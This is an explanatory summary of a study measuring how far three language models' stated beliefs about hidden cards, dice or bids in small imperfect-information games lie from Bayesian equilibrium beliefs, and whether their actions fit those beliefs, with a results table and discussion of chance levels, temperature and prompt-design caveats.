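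*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) measured belief distance for three language models (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral NeMo) with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex), with four opponents in each game. At every decision, one prompt asked for an action and a separate prompt asked for the probabilities of the opponent's hidden card, die, bid or pieces. The reference was a computed equilibrium, and the correct belief was the one Bayes' rule gives against an opponent who plays that equilibrium. The models were not trained on the equilibrium player's games, so the study measures their distance from the reference rather than how well they copied it.

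The last two columns below show how often a model's action was a best response to its own stated belief, and how often a random legal action would have been.

| Model | Distance of stated belief | Distance if the belief never changed | Action fits stated belief | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.175 | 53% | 38% |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.180 | 39% | 36% |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.167 | 43% | 38% |

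All three models would have scored better by stating the correct starting probabilities and never updating them. The distances in the table understate the models' error at later decisions because they include each player's first decision, when the starting probabilities are often still correct or nearly so. At later decisions, the models' stated beliefs were between 0.420 and 0.428 from the correct ones. Giving the models a summary and transcript of earlier hands increased the average distance for all three.

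The chance level matters because it varies widely between games. Qwen's actions fitted its beliefs 63% of the time in Kuhn poker, where chance is 50%, and 44% of the time in Liar's Dice, where chance is 14%. The Liar's Dice result is therefore better evidence that actions and beliefs are connected.

An action can also fit a belief by accident if the model always does the same thing. Kingston and colleagues found that the model's action never changed in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium player's most likely action changed with the situation. Among combinations where the model's action changed at more than half of its decisions, the fit was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

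Some of this constancy came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The main results use a temperature of 0, at which the model always gives its most likely answer. When Kingston and colleagues raised it to 0.2, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 of the 46 they could assess to 5 of 50. In Kuhn poker, OLMo went from never varying its action to always varying it. The belief distances hardly changed, ranging from 0.252 to 0.298.

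The belief distances have a different weakness because they depend on the choice of equilibrium. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks and the second player holds a Q. If the reference equilibrium has *a* = 1/3, the first player always bets a K, so the hidden card must be a J. If it has *a* = 0, the first player checks every card, so J and K are equally likely. The same stated belief can therefore be at distance 0 under one equilibrium and 1/2 under another. The distances also penalise a model for correctly judging an opponent who doesn't play the equilibrium, such as the one in the study that always bets.

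The comparison between beliefs and actions is also uncertain because the two prompts differed. The belief prompt described an opponent who can't be exploited, while the action prompt didn't describe the opponent at all. A model could therefore have acted sensibly but assumed a different kind of opponent than it did when reporting its beliefs. The belief prompt also laid out the steps of the update, so a poor score partly reflects failure to follow instructions. Kingston and colleagues plan to repeat the test with matching prompts and to run it on larger models, including ones that reason before answering.
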